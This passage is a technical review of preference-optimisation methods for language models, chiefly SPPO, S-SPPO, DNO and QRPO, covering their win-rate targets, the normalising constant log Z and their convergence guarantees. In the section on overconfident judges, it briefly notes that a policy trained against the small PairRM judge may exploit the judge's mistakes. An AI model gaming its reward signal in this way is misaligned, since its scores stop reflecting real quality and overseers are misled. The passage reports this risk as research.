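Such noise does not bias a squared loss. He and colleagues show that a single win or loss against a fresh sample can even replace the win rate. A beats a fresh sample 64% of the time, so if x stands for the fitted value, the average loss over individual verdicts is

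0.64 × (x − 1)² + 0.36 × x² = (x − 0.64)² + 0.23

The minimum is at the true win rate, and the noise only adds a constant to the expected loss. When both responses in a pair are fresh samples, each also serves as the other's opponent. Labeling the winner 1 and the loser 0, then subtracting 1/2 from each label, gives the pairwise form (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)². These hard labels are therefore a valid shortcut if there are enough pairs for the verdicts to average out.

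Choosing the best and worst of five samples breaks that condition, because the opponent is no longer a typical sample. If SPPO keeps A and C, and A beats C nine times in ten, comparisons between the two would give average targets of +0.4 for A and −0.4 for C. The targets matching their win rates are +0.14 and −0.29. Averaging PairRM's probabilities over all five samples avoids most of this exaggeration. The selection still affects which responses the model trains on, but each response's target remains an estimate of its own win rate.

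Wu and colleagues tested how much the number of opponents used to estimate win rates matters. They sampled five responses and used the PairRM scores to pick the best and worst, but estimated the win rates either from all five (K = 5) or from the selected pair alone (K = 2). With K = 2, the chosen response's win rate is the average of one half, its win rate against itself, and its probability of beating the rejected response. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, K = 5 did better after the first round. The difference shrank in later rounds, and K = 2 lengthened the answers less. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimates.

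The test supports a narrower conclusion, partly because two effects of using K = 2 offset each other. The winning response's comparison with itself gets more weight, which pulls its estimate towards one half, but its only other opponent is the weakest of the five responses, which pushes the estimate up. Suppose the winner beats the other four with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the rejected response is the one it beats with probability 0.9. The winner's K = 2 estimate is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7, the same as its K = 5 estimate. Both versions also train on the same kind of pair, selected using all the comparisons, so the experiment shows that a rough target is good enough when the pair is well chosen, but not that two samples per prompt would be enough.

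Even at K = 5, comparing a response with itself shrinks the targets. A fresh sample from a real model almost never repeats a long response word for word, so the true win rate includes almost no such ties. Including one tie among five comparisons multiplies the expected distance from 1/2 by 4/5, the same effect as reducing eta by a fifth. At K = 2 with randomly drawn responses, the factor would be 1/2.

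### When the judge is overconfident

More samples cannot correct errors in PairRM itself. *RSPO* (2025) warns that a model this small may misjudge responses unlike its training data, and a policy trained against it may then exploit those mistakes. SPPO has little protection against this over several rounds, because the reference policy moves along with the model being trained. *RSPO* therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the original fine-tuned model.

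Wu and colleagues argue that their models did not over-optimise against PairRM. When they used PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses at test time, results on AlpacaEval 2.0 still improved after three rounds of SPPO, so PairRM evidently still ranked better responses above worse ones. But SPPO also depends on the size of PairRM's probabilities, which set how much training should raise or lower each response's probability. A judge can rank responses well and still give probabilities that are much too close to 0 or 1.

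Chen and colleagues examined how confident PairRM is when it compares similar responses. They measured the similarity of the chosen and rejected responses by encoding each as a vector with a small text encoder and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If two responses mean the same thing, an accurate judge should give each a win rate near one half. PairRM's win rates were often far from one half even when the similarity exceeded 0.9, and the pattern was the same with two other encoders. Two paraphrases with estimated win rates of 0.9 and 0.1 get targets of +0.4 × eta and −0.4 × eta, so training pushes the model to make one much more likely and the other much less likely. Chen and colleagues argue that fitting such targets teaches the model noise and destabilises later rounds.

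Their method, S-SPPO, pulls the win rates of similar responses towards one half:

adjusted win rate = 1/2 + (1 − similarity) × (win rate − 1/2)

Negative similarities count as zero. At a similarity of 0.95, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52, and the target shrinks from 0.4 × eta to 0.02 × eta. At a similarity of 0.2, the same win rate falls only to 0.82.

The pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scored of five responses. If PairRM ranked them correctly and those two are equally good, the three in between should be too, and all five deserve a win rate of one half. The selection rule therefore largely prevents pairs of equally good answers that both beat everything else the model writes, for which one half might seem the wrong value.

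S-SPPO also adds a second term to the loss, which pushes apart the network's representations of the two responses. This term is a weight, lambda, times the dot product of their normalised final hidden states. Chen and colleagues worry that with many targets near zero, the model could stop being able to tell responses apart. The two parts of the loss partly conflict, since one treats similar responses as equal and the other makes the model represent them differently. In their tests, performance was best with lambda between about 0.1 and 1 and worse when it was much larger.

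Chen and colleagues prove that the adjusted probabilities for a pair still sum to one, because similarity is the same in both directions. The game therefore keeps the structure that SPPO's theorem needs, but its equilibrium can change. In the cycle of U, V and W, suppose U and V have a similarity of 0.5 and the other pairs have zero. This halves U's advantage over V and moves the equilibrium from one third each to 0.4 for U, 0.4 for V and 0.2 for W. The proof adjusts each pairwise probability separately, but the algorithm adjusts an average win rate using the similarity of one pair.

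A further bound, on the effect of the repulsion term, is uninformative at the settings used. It caps the probability that a challenger beats the equilibrium policy at 1/2 + 2 × lambda × M, where M is the largest possible size of the dot product. Normalised vectors make M equal to 1, and Chen and colleagues set lambda to 1, so the cap is 2.5, while no probability can exceed 1.

After three rounds on Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO had a modestly higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than SPPO, at 47.5% compared with 44.8%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Adjusting the win rates alone gave 46.2%, and the repulsion term alone gave 45.2%. The SPPO figures come from Wu and colleagues' released models, so part of the gap between SPPO and S-SPPO may reflect differences in training set-up. This does not affect the comparison between 46.2% and 47.5%.

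The evidence that SPPO becomes unstable is weaker. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, the Llama model's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 between the first and third rounds of SPPO, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. Chen and colleagues call the fall a severe collapse, but it is smaller than the standard error of a score near 30%, which is roughly two points. When the starting model was Mistral-7B, SPPO's Arena-Hard score rose in every round, from 18.7 to 23.3.

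It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising paraphrases. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt tend to be fairly similar, as Chen and colleagues note, so the adjustment shrinks most targets, not only those of near-duplicates. A smaller eta would also shrink the targets. Their ablations vary the encoder and lambda but include no run that shrinks all targets by the same factor.

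Two responses can also have similar wording but differ in quality, as when two solutions to an equation differ by one minus sign. The adjustment would then weaken a correct preference, but it cannot reverse one because 1 − similarity is never negative. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, S-SPPO scored slightly above SPPO with both starting models. Chen and colleagues still limit their claims to general conversation and leave advanced mathematics and code to encoders that can detect such small differences. S-SPPO adds only about five seconds per round and raises peak GPU memory from 67 GB to 73 GB.

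## Setting the normalising constant and the scale of the targets

Replacing log Z with eta/2 shifts all of SPPO's targets for a prompt by the same amount, log Z − eta/2. Such a common shift doesn't change DPO's loss, so the constant is important to how SPPO differs from DPO. With eta = 1, the shift was only 0.013 nats in the running example. With eta = 1000, the value Wu and colleagues used, the shift can determine whether a winning response's target is positive or negative.

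### Why the constant is too low

Z is the average of exp(eta × win rate) over the old policy's responses. Jensen's inequality says that the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, because the exponential curve bends upwards. Win rates average 1/2, so

log Z ≥ eta/2

The two sides are equal only when every response wins half its comparisons. Otherwise all of SPPO's targets are too high, by an amount that grows with eta.

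At eta = 10, which corresponds to DPO's usual beta of 0.1, log Z in the example is 5.81 and eta/2 is 5:

| Response | Old probability | Ideal log-ratio | Ideal new probability | SPPO target | Probability implied by the target | Closest possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.59 | 0.905 | +1.4 | 2.03 | 0.836 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.21 | 0.090 | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.153 |
| C | 0.2 | −3.71 | 0.005 | −2.9 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

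The implied probabilities add up to about 2.24, so no policy can meet all three targets. The last column gives the policy with the smallest squared error when each response is weighted by its old probability. This policy moves less than the ideal update. A's probability ends at 0.836 instead of 0.905, and the new policy beats the old one 60.8% of the time instead of 62.2%.

Expanding the square shows where this caution comes from. Apart from a term that does not depend on the new policy, SPPO's loss with eta/2 equals the loss with the true log Z plus

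2 × (log Z − eta/2) × average fall in log-probability of the old policy's responses

The average fall in log-probability over the old policy's responses is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. A constant that is too low therefore penalises the new policy for moving away from what the old policy used to write. The average is no longer a KL divergence if training keeps only the best and worst responses instead of an ordinary sample from the old policy.

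### Random preferences and strict rankings

Wu and colleagues support their choice of eta/2 by working out Z in two extreme cases, each with a very large number of responses.

In the disordered case, a coin flip for each pair decides which of the two responses always wins. Every response then wins about half of its many comparisons, and log Z approaches eta/2.

In the ordered case, the responses have a strict ranking and the higher one always wins. A response's win rate is then the fraction of responses ranked below it, so the win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the exponential over that range gives

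log Z = log((exp(eta) − 1) / eta)

A strict ranking spreads the win rates as widely as any pattern of preferences can, so log Z always lies between these two values. The range is 0.5 to 0.541 at eta = 1 and 500 to about 993 at eta = 1000.

Suppose the responses are strictly ranked, eta is 1000, and training compares a response with a win rate of 0.9 to one with a win rate of 0.1. The exact targets are 900 − 993 = −93 and 100 − 993 = −893, while SPPO's are +400 and −400. The margin is 800 either way, but the exact targets make both responses less likely, while SPPO's make the better one more likely. Under the exact targets, only responses with a win rate above 0.993 gain probability, because the best ones take nearly all of it.

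SPPO's upward push on winners therefore comes from the constant eta/2, and the multiplicative-weights update does not produce that push at this value of eta. Wu and colleagues present the winner's positive target as an advantage over DPO and IPO. It may well be one, but their convergence theorem does not support this claim, because the theorem uses the true log Z. The conflict also depends on the size of eta. Under a strict ranking, a response with a win rate of 0.9 has a positive exact target as long as eta is below about 36.

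Some winning responses also cannot reach a target of +400. A response's probability cannot exceed one, so its log-ratio cannot exceed the negative of its starting log-probability. This limit is 139 for the 200-token response with a log-probability of −139 nats. At this scale, the target mainly determines whether training raises or lowers a response's log-probability, and how strongly.

Wu and colleagues chose the disordered value because irrational and cyclic preferences partly motivate their method. But if every response had a win rate of 1/2, every target would be zero and the model would have nothing to learn. Small departures from that case also matter when eta is large. If the win rates followed a normal distribution around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.01, log Z would exceed eta/2 by 50 nats at eta = 1000. Wu and colleagues suggest tuning the constant as a hyperparameter between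 eta/2 and eta.

### The first training step matches DPO's

At eta = 1000, SPPO also starts out much closer to DPO than the different shapes of their losses suggest. This comparison follows from the published formulas, not from measurements of a training run.

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. For a single pair, a step of gradient descent is proportional to:

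- DPO: s × (g_w − g_l), where s = beta / (1 + exp(beta × margin))
- SPPO: (target of w − log-ratio of w) × g_w + (target of l − log-ratio of l) × g_l

All log-ratios start at zero, so with targets of +400 and −400, SPPO's first step is proportional to 400 × (g_w − g_l), which is parallel to DPO's. The targets are always symmetric with hard labels, and also when SPPO estimates both win rates from the selected pair alone, because the two win rates then add up to one. When SPPO uses five samples, the targets are often only roughly symmetric.

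The steps differ in length, but optimisers such as Adam remove most of that difference by rescaling gradients. DPO initially weights every pair in a batch equally, while SPPO gives more weight to pairs with larger targets.

Because the first steps are parallel, they carry the same risk. A small step along g_w − g_l changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

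The second product measures how much the two gradients overlap. If it is larger than the first product, the chosen response becomes less likely. On a pair with symmetric targets, this happens under SPPO exactly when it happens under DPO.

SPPO's later pull back towards the target can repair the damage, but how much it helps depends on the size of the targets. Suppose training has lowered both responses, so that their log-ratios are −10 and −30, and their win rates are 0.9 and 0.1:

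| eta | Targets | Upward weight on the chosen response | Downward weight on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | +400 and −400 | 410 | 370 |
| 20 | +8 and −8 | 18 | −22 |

At eta = 1000, SPPO still pushes the two responses apart with almost equal force. At eta = 20, the rejected response has fallen below its target, so its weight is negative and the loss now pushes it up as well.

Each step has one part that moves the two responses' log-ratios in opposite directions and another that moves them together. With symmetric targets, the shared part is the negative of the average log-ratio, so it is 20 here for any eta. The opposing part is 390 at eta = 1000 and −2 at eta = 20. A large eta therefore leaves the shared correction unchanged but makes it much smaller than the push on the margin.

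Writing a and b again for beta times the two log-ratios, with beta = 1/eta, and expanding both losses around the start of training gives:

- SPPO: 1/2 − (a − b) + a² + b²
- DPO: log 2 − (a − b)/2 + (a − b)²/8, plus much smaller terms

At eta = 1000, log-ratios of −10 and −30 correspond to a = −0.01 and b = −0.03. The linear term lowers SPPO's loss by 0.02, while the squared terms add only 0.001. SPPO with eta = 1000 and DPO with beta = 0.001 therefore make nearly the same updates on a pair with hard labels until the log-ratios become comparable in size to the targets.

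At DPO's usual beta of 0.1, its push drops to 24% of its initial strength by a margin of 20 nats, while the opposing part of SPPO's push remains at 97.5%. Comparing SPPO at eta = 1000 with DPO at beta = 0.1 therefore changes the strength of regularisation a hundredfold as well as the form of the loss.

Wu and colleagues also stop training early. In each round they keep the model after one pass over the prompts, about 310 steps with 64 examples per batch. They plan the learning-rate schedule for 18 passes, with the first tenth used to warm up to a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the rate is only a little over half its peak when they stop. With so little training, many log-ratios probably stay far from targets of several hundred nats.

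### The constant as a policy-gradient baseline

Wu and colleagues argue that the constant need not be exact, because it plays the role of a baseline in a policy gradient. A policy-gradient method samples responses from the current policy and multiplies each one's gradient by its reward minus a baseline. If the reward is the win rate, the gradient of the RLHF objective is

average of (win rate of y − beta × log-ratio of y − baseline) × g_y

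In SPPO the baseline is 1/2. (The published equation that links this gradient to the squared loss omits a factor of 1/2, which changes only the length of the step.)

The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the response. Probabilities sum to one, so g_y averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore changes the gradient's noise but not its expected value.

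SPPO's constant, 1/2, is a sensible baseline at the start of a round, and the exact constant, log Z / eta, is sensible at the end. The objective starts at 1/2 and, as Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, equals log Z / eta at its optimum. In the example with eta = 10, it rises from 0.5 to 0.581 over an ideal round.

The baseline argument holds fully only for fresh, unselected samples. After the first step in each SPPO round, the responses no longer come from the policy SPPO is updating, so the average of g_y is no longer zero and the constant begins to matter through the extra penalty derived above.

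In practice, SPPO trains on the best and worst of five responses. Because of this selection, their gradients, g_w and g_l, need not average to zero, so the normalising constant changes the direction of the expected update even at the first step. With targets of +400 and −400, the step is 400 × (g_w − g_l). With the exact targets of −93 and −893, it would be −93 × g_w − 893 × g_l, which pushes the probability of both responses down.

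Training on all five responses would bring SPPO closer to the theory. The responses' estimated win rates average exactly 1/2, so the five targets add up to zero. Switching to the exact constant would then subtract 493 from every target in the strict-ranking example. This shift's effect on the first step would average out over many samples, but it would add a lot of noise.

### The same constant in reinforcement learning

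Moonshot AI used a similar approximation in reinforcement learning for its large language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. The company replaced log Z with the mean reward of the sampled responses, divided by the regularisation strength. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, call this method PMD-mean, after policy mirror descent, the general name for repeated updates of this kind.

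PMD-mean fits each log-ratio to (reward − mean reward) / tau, where tau plays the same role as beta. If the reward is the win rate, the mean is always 1/2 and the loss is the same as SPPO's. The analysis by Xu and colleagues therefore also applies to SPPO if the win rates are exact and the training sample is unselected. SPPO has the advantage that its mean is known in advance, while PMD-mean has to estimate it.

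Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy under this loss maximises

average reward − tau × KL divergence − (lambda / (2 × tau)) × chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the old policy's responses. It increases with the square of the probability ratio, so it restrains large gains more strongly than the KL divergence does. Lambda takes whatever value makes the new probabilities sum to one.

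The proof minimises the squared error under that condition. At the minimum, every response satisfies

log-ratio of y + (lambda / tau²) × exp(log-ratio of y) = target of y

Maximising the objective with the two penalties gives the same equation, so the two problems have the same solution. Since exp(log-ratio) is the factor by which a response's probability has changed, responses that gain the most fall furthest short of their targets. In the example with eta = 10, lambda / tau² is 0.53, and A ends 0.89 nats below its target while C ends 0.03 nats below.

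The ratio of the chi-squared penalty's weight to the KL penalty's weight is lambda / (2 × tau²). For A, B and C it is about 0.27 at eta = 10 and about 35 at eta = 1000. Idealised SPPO at the published setting therefore has almost no KL penalty, but its constant adds a much larger, implicit chi-squared penalty.

In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, this penalty makes updates smaller when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose 10% of the model's answers are correct, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and tau is 0.05. In one round, the exact update raises the share of correct answers to almost 100%, while the mean-reward version raises it to 90%. SPPO is not sensitive to difficulty in this way, because the mean win rate is 1/2 on easy and hard prompts alike. Its extra penalty depends only on how widely the win rates spread.

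Xu and colleagues also compared the mean-reward constant with an estimate of Z from the sampled answers, using mathematics problems and 16 answers per prompt. Training was stable with the mean, but with the estimated Z it was highly unstable and could collapse, even at a much larger tau. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the mean-reward constant averaged 19.6% on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 13.8% for GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

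Xu and colleagues' best 7B runs included one with tau = 0.005. Rewards were −1 or +1, so the targets could reach 400 nats in either direction, the same size as SPPO's. This is good evidence that a constant known to be too low can work well with very large targets. However, they trained on every sampled answer and divided each one's loss by its length, while SPPO keeps only two responses and doesn't divide the loss by length.

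### An exact constant from quantiles

Matrenok and colleagues observe that Z depends only on the distribution of rewards under the reference policy, so anyone who knows that distribution can calculate Z exactly without summing over texts. Their method, QRPO, creates a known distribution by replacing each reward with its quantile, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher.

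If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. The partition function is then

Z = beta × (exp(1/beta) − 1)

With eta = 1/beta, this is the formula Wu and colleagues derived for a strict ranking. When a score ranks the responses strictly, a response's quantile is its win rate. QRPO fits each log-ratio to (quantile / beta) − log Z with a squared loss, so under a strict ranking it is SPPO's regression with the exact normalising constant.

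A response gains probability only if its quantile exceeds beta × log Z. That threshold is about 0.77 for beta = 0.1, 0.95 for 0.01 and 0.99 for 0.001. When the training responses come from the reference policy, the targets therefore raise the probability of only the top 23%, 5% or 1% of them. In one preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. The chosen responses became more likely at beta = 0.1, but both kinds became less likely at 0.01 and below.

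Both responses can lose probability at the optimum, because responses better than both should gain it. But the loss on a small sample does not specify which other texts will gain it, and the model may generalise badly. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results with beta = 0.0003, about a third of the 0.001 that matches SPPO's eta. Runs with such small values improved quickly at first but later deteriorated sharply.

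For models that must handle many kinds of task, they recommend a larger beta over several rounds, with new samples each round. For a fixed reward, N rounds at beta have the same optimum as one round at beta / N. SPPO's rounds accumulate in much the same way. After three ideal rounds at eta = 1000, a response's log-ratio to the original model would be 1000 times the sum of its three win rates, minus a constant.

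To test QRPO, Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method. With a Llama 8B model trained on Magpie-Air, QRPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.7% for DPO. With Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, both scored 38.8%. They did not test SPPO, and QRPO also differs from DPO in its reward signal, so the results do not isolate the effect of the normalising constant.

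QRPO's constant would be exact for SPPO only if SPPO's win rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the judge is often uncertain, or its preferences contain cycles, win rates are closer to 1/2. The true log Z is then below the strict-ranking value, so using QRPO's constant would make the targets too low instead of too high.

### Estimating Z from samples

Another option is to estimate Z by averaging exp(reward / beta) over responses sampled from the reference policy. A few high rewards dominate this average, so the estimate can be extremely noisy. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for rewards with a standard normal distribution and beta = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

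Win rates are less troublesome because they cannot exceed one. But under a strict ranking, the variance of exp(eta × win rate) is still about eta/2 times the square of its mean when eta is large. SPPO draws five samples, and at eta = 1000 even 500 would leave a standard error as large as Z.

The estimate is also biased for log Z, which is the quantity that matters here. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* that the sample average is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm underestimates log Z on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality again, because the logarithm is concave. They bound the bias by a quantity inversely proportional to the number of samples.

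The same reasoning also sets a lower limit for SPPO. With exact win rates, the estimate from a single sampled response is eta × its win rate, which averages eta/2. More samples raise the average estimate towards log Z. SPPO's constant, eta/2, therefore equals the average one-sample estimate, without the noise.

CBPO, a method from Cheng and colleagues, estimates Z once per prompt from 24 responses and keeps it fixed while training on mathematics problems. When they changed only the number of reference responses used for the estimate, the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 42.4% with 8 responses to 45.3% with 32. Better estimates of Z helped, which appears to contrast with the instability that Xu and colleagues saw.

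The two results are compatible. Xu and colleagues' analysis predicts large errors when the number of samples is small compared with one divided by the share of correct answers, and they re-estimated Z in every round. CBPO makes one larger estimate per prompt against a fixed reference. When the total number of responses is fixed, a larger estimate leaves fewer to sample from the model in training. With 40 generated responses per prompt, using 24 for the estimate and 16 from the model in training gave 44.6%, while using 32 and 8 gave 42.3%.

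A*-PO, which Cheng and colleagues compare with their own method, avoids much of the noise by estimating beta × log Z with beta = 0.5 and then setting the targets with beta = 0.001. The estimate is much more stable at the larger value because no single reward dominates the average, but it no longer matches the ideal update for beta = 0.001. Under a strict ranking, this procedure would give a baseline of 0.581, much closer to the mean of 0.5 than to the exact value of 0.993.

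*Direct Reward Optimization* instead trains a second network to predict the normalising constant for each prompt. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, criticise training the two networks together as unstable. They compute the constant directly from the dataset by summing reference probability × exp(reward / tau) over each prompt's responses.

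The true Z sums the same terms over every possible text, and the few responses in a dataset normally account for almost none of the total. Faye and colleagues' formula therefore sets the constant far too low. Under its targets, the probabilities of the dataset's responses to a prompt add up to one. With four equally rewarded responses that each have a log-probability of −139 nats, every target would be +137.6, even if all four were poor.

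They report better results than supervised fine-tuning, DRO and KTO, another method for individually rated responses. These results do not validate the estimate of Z, because a shift common to all targets preserves the differences between them. The shift does, however, make the loss push strongly towards imitating the whole dataset, much as supervised fine-tuning does.

Applying the workable constants to strictly ranked responses at eta = 1000 gives these targets, with the sampled values averaged over many draws:

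| Constant in place of log Z | Value | Target at win rate 0.9 | Target at win rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eta/2, as in SPPO and PMD-mean | 500 | +400 | −400 |
| Two values of beta, as in A*-PO | 581 | +319 | −481 |
| Estimate from 5 samples | about 832 | +68 | −732 |
| Estimate from 24 samples, the number in CBPO | about 957 | −57 | −857 |
| Exact, as in QRPO | 993 | −93 | −893 |

With five samples, the constant would also vary by about 140 nats from one draw to another, enough to change the sign of the winner's target.

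## Fitting differences in win rate with Direct Nash Optimization

SPPO needs a value for log Z because it gives every response its own target. DNO starts from the same ideal update but compares two responses to the same prompt, so log Z cancels, as it does in DPO. Rosset and colleagues derived a loss that fits the difference between the two win rates, but in their experiments they used the DPO loss on selected pairs instead.

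### The derived loss

Rearranging the ideal update gives a response's win rate in terms of the new policy:

win rate of y = beta × log-ratio of y + beta × log Z

Rosset and colleagues call the right-hand side the policy's internal reward and describe DNO as regressing it towards the win rate. That wording makes DNO sound like SPPO, with a separate target for each response. But the loss contains only the difference between two responses:

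win rate of y1 − win rate of y2 = beta × (log-ratio of y1 − log-ratio of y2) = beta × margin

DNO turns both sides into probabilities with the logistic function, sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and compares them by cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities:

- label = sigma(win rate of y1 − win rate of y2)
- prediction = sigma(beta × margin)
- DNO loss = −label × log(prediction) − (1 − label) × log(1 − prediction)

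With a label of 1, this is the DPO loss. With any other label, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label, which happens when the margin equals the win-rate difference divided by beta. In the running example, A and C have win rates of 0.64 and 0.21. The difference is 0.43, so the label is 0.606 and the best margin at beta = 1 is 0.43 nats, the same as in the ideal update.

DNO's label for A against C depends on how each response does against everything the policy writes. A soft DPO label would instead be the probability that A beats C, which is 0.9, and would put the best margin at 2.2 nats. The two labels also differ when preferences form a cycle. If the policy produces U, V and W equally often, all three win rates are one half, so DNO's best margin between any two is zero. A soft DPO label for U against V would be 2/3, which favours U by 0.69 nats.

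A common shift of both log-ratios still costs nothing. The table compares two policies that training on A and C could produce, with beta = eta = 1 and SPPO's targets set from the same win rates:

| Policy | A | B | C | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of C | Margin | DNO loss | SPPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.104 |
| Ideal update | 0.568 | 0.285 | 0.148 | +0.127 | −0.303 | 0.43 | 0.671 | 0.0003 |
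| B gains | 0.400 | 0.496 | 0.104 | −0.223 | −0.653 | 0.43 | 0.671 | 0.264 |

In the last row, the best response has become less likely, and the policy beats the old one 50.6% of the time instead of 52.5%. DNO's loss is at its minimum in both cases, so its soft label, like DPO's, limits only the margin.

As with DPO, this freedom disappears if the policy fits every pair of possible responses. DNO then reproduces the ideal update exactly, while SPPO still has an error because it replaces log Z with eta/2. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) shows the corresponding result for a closely related loss.

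### What the guarantees cover

The ideal update produces a policy that beats the old one at least half the time, but a trained network only approximates that update. Rosset and colleagues' main theorem bounds the error for a single round:

average squared distance ≤ constant × C × R² × log(number of policies / delta) / N

The distance is the total variation between the trained policy and the ideal one. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. N is the number of training pairs, delta is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and R is the largest log-ratio any policy in the class can reach. The theorem assumes that R is finite and that the network can represent the ideal update.

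Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, a trained policy within total variation distance d of the ideal policy has a win rate against the old policy at most d below the ideal policy's. In the example, the ideal policy wins 52.5% of the time, so the trained policy still wins at least 50% of the time if the distance is no more than 0.025.

The remaining factor, C, is the concentrability coefficient. It is the squared error in the margins on responses from the ideal and trained policies, divided by the squared error on the training pairs. Suppose all training pairs compare response A with response C, and the result is the policy that favours B. The error on the training pairs is zero, but the margins involving B are wrong, so the coefficient is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. A common shift is thus compatible with the theorem, which applies only when the training pairs cover the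 responses the policies produce.

The bound's numerical value is useless for a large model. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters can represent so many policies that the natural logarithm of their number is about 78 billion, while there are only tens of thousands of training pairs. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, add that nothing guarantees that C is small or that a neural network can represent the ideal update.

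The theorem is more useful for deciding how to sample responses. C is smallest when the training pairs resemble what the ideal and trained policies would generate. One round of fine-tuning changes a model only moderately, so Rosset and colleagues conclude that both responses should come from the current policy or something close to it. They contrast this with fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, where, in theory, it is better to draw the two responses from different sources.

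Convergence to the Nash equilibrium takes more than one accurate round, so Rosset and colleagues rely on an earlier proof about the average of the policies. That proof assumes that every round produces the ideal update exactly. They expect the errors from each round to add to that result but do not prove it. Gao and colleagues object that accuracy on every possible response is an extremely strong condition, well beyond what supervised learning can guarantee. Their objection applies to the convergence argument but not to the one-round theorem, which assumes good coverage instead.

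### DNO as run

Rosset and colleagues' practical algorithm starts each round with about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The current model generates five responses to each prompt, at temperature 0.7 and with the least likely tokens excluded. These responses are more typical than samples from the model's full distribution, which SPPO uses. GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, supplies a sixth response.

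GPT-4-Turbo also acts as the judge. It scores the six answers side by side, giving each up to 6 points for qualities such as correctness, expert knowledge and conciseness. These scores are used in place of win rates. Because they rank the answers on a single scale, possibly with ties, they cannot represent a cycle within a prompt, although cycles were a main reason for using general preferences.

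The algorithm then builds training pairs in which the chosen response scores 5 or 6 and the rejected one scores at least two points less. If the chosen response came from the model being trained, a gap of one point is enough, because GPT-4-Turbo seldom scores its own answers below 5. Suppose the model's five responses score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and GPT-4-Turbo's answer scores 5. The response with 6 forms a pair with each of the other five, the model's response with 5 forms three pairs, and GPT-4-Turbo's answer forms two, for a total of ten. If every answer to a prompt scores below 5, the prompt yields no pairs.

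In the first round, GPT-4-Turbo's answer was the chosen response in about half of the roughly 61,000 new pairs. By the third round, the model's own response beat GPT-4-Turbo's in 64% of new pairs.

Each round also reuses up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that, to keep the model from returning to earlier mistakes. The reference policy is the model at the start of the current round, so a reused pair starts again with a margin of zero. The model then trains for at most one pass over the data, using the DPO loss with beta set to 0.1 or 0.05.

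Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the procedure with GPT-4o as judge and two open-weight models. Three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. They also report weaknesses in the rating step. GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer scores than there were answers, and those prompts contributed no pairs. The stronger model's answer always came last in the query, so any position bias in the judge affected that answer systematically.

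### From soft labels to hard ones

Rosset and colleagues say they dropped the derived loss because its labels depend on exact win rates, which a handful of samples cannot provide. They therefore look for pairs whose label would be close to 1, so that the DPO loss could replace the derived one.

No pair qualifies with the loss as it stands, because win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 and the label is at most sigma(1), about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues address this by multiplying both the win rates and beta by the same constant c. The ideal update depends only on the win rate divided by beta, so it doesn't change, but the labels move towards 0 and 1. With c = 10, the label for A against C rises from 0.606 to 0.987 and beta rises from 1 to 10, so the best margin is still 0.43.

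The next step, rounding 0.987 up to 1, changes the loss much more. It gives the DPO loss with a hard label, which has no best margin and so lacks the finite target that distinguished the derived loss from DPO.

Because of the filter on rating gaps, c doesn't have to be very large. To reach a label of 0.99, c must be 4.6 for a pair with the largest possible win-rate difference, 10.7 for A against C, and 25.5 for A against B, whose win rates differ by only 0.18. Rosset and colleagues want to avoid a large c because it raises the coefficient on the margin, which weakens their error bound.

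This reasoning also changes what beta means. If the labels are really 0.99 and beta is 0.1 after rescaling, the optimal margin is 46 nats. With beta = 0.1 and no rescaling, the derived loss has an optimal margin of 4.3 nats for A against C, and at most 10 for any pair. Practical DNO therefore corresponds to a much larger step than the derived loss at the same beta, and with hard labels, how much of that step the model takes depends on how long it trains.

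Hard labels also discard the size of each preference. The derived loss initially gives the pair A and C 2.4 times as much weight as the pair A and B. Tsai and colleagues point out that the DPO loss initially gives every pair the same weight, however far apart its ratings are.

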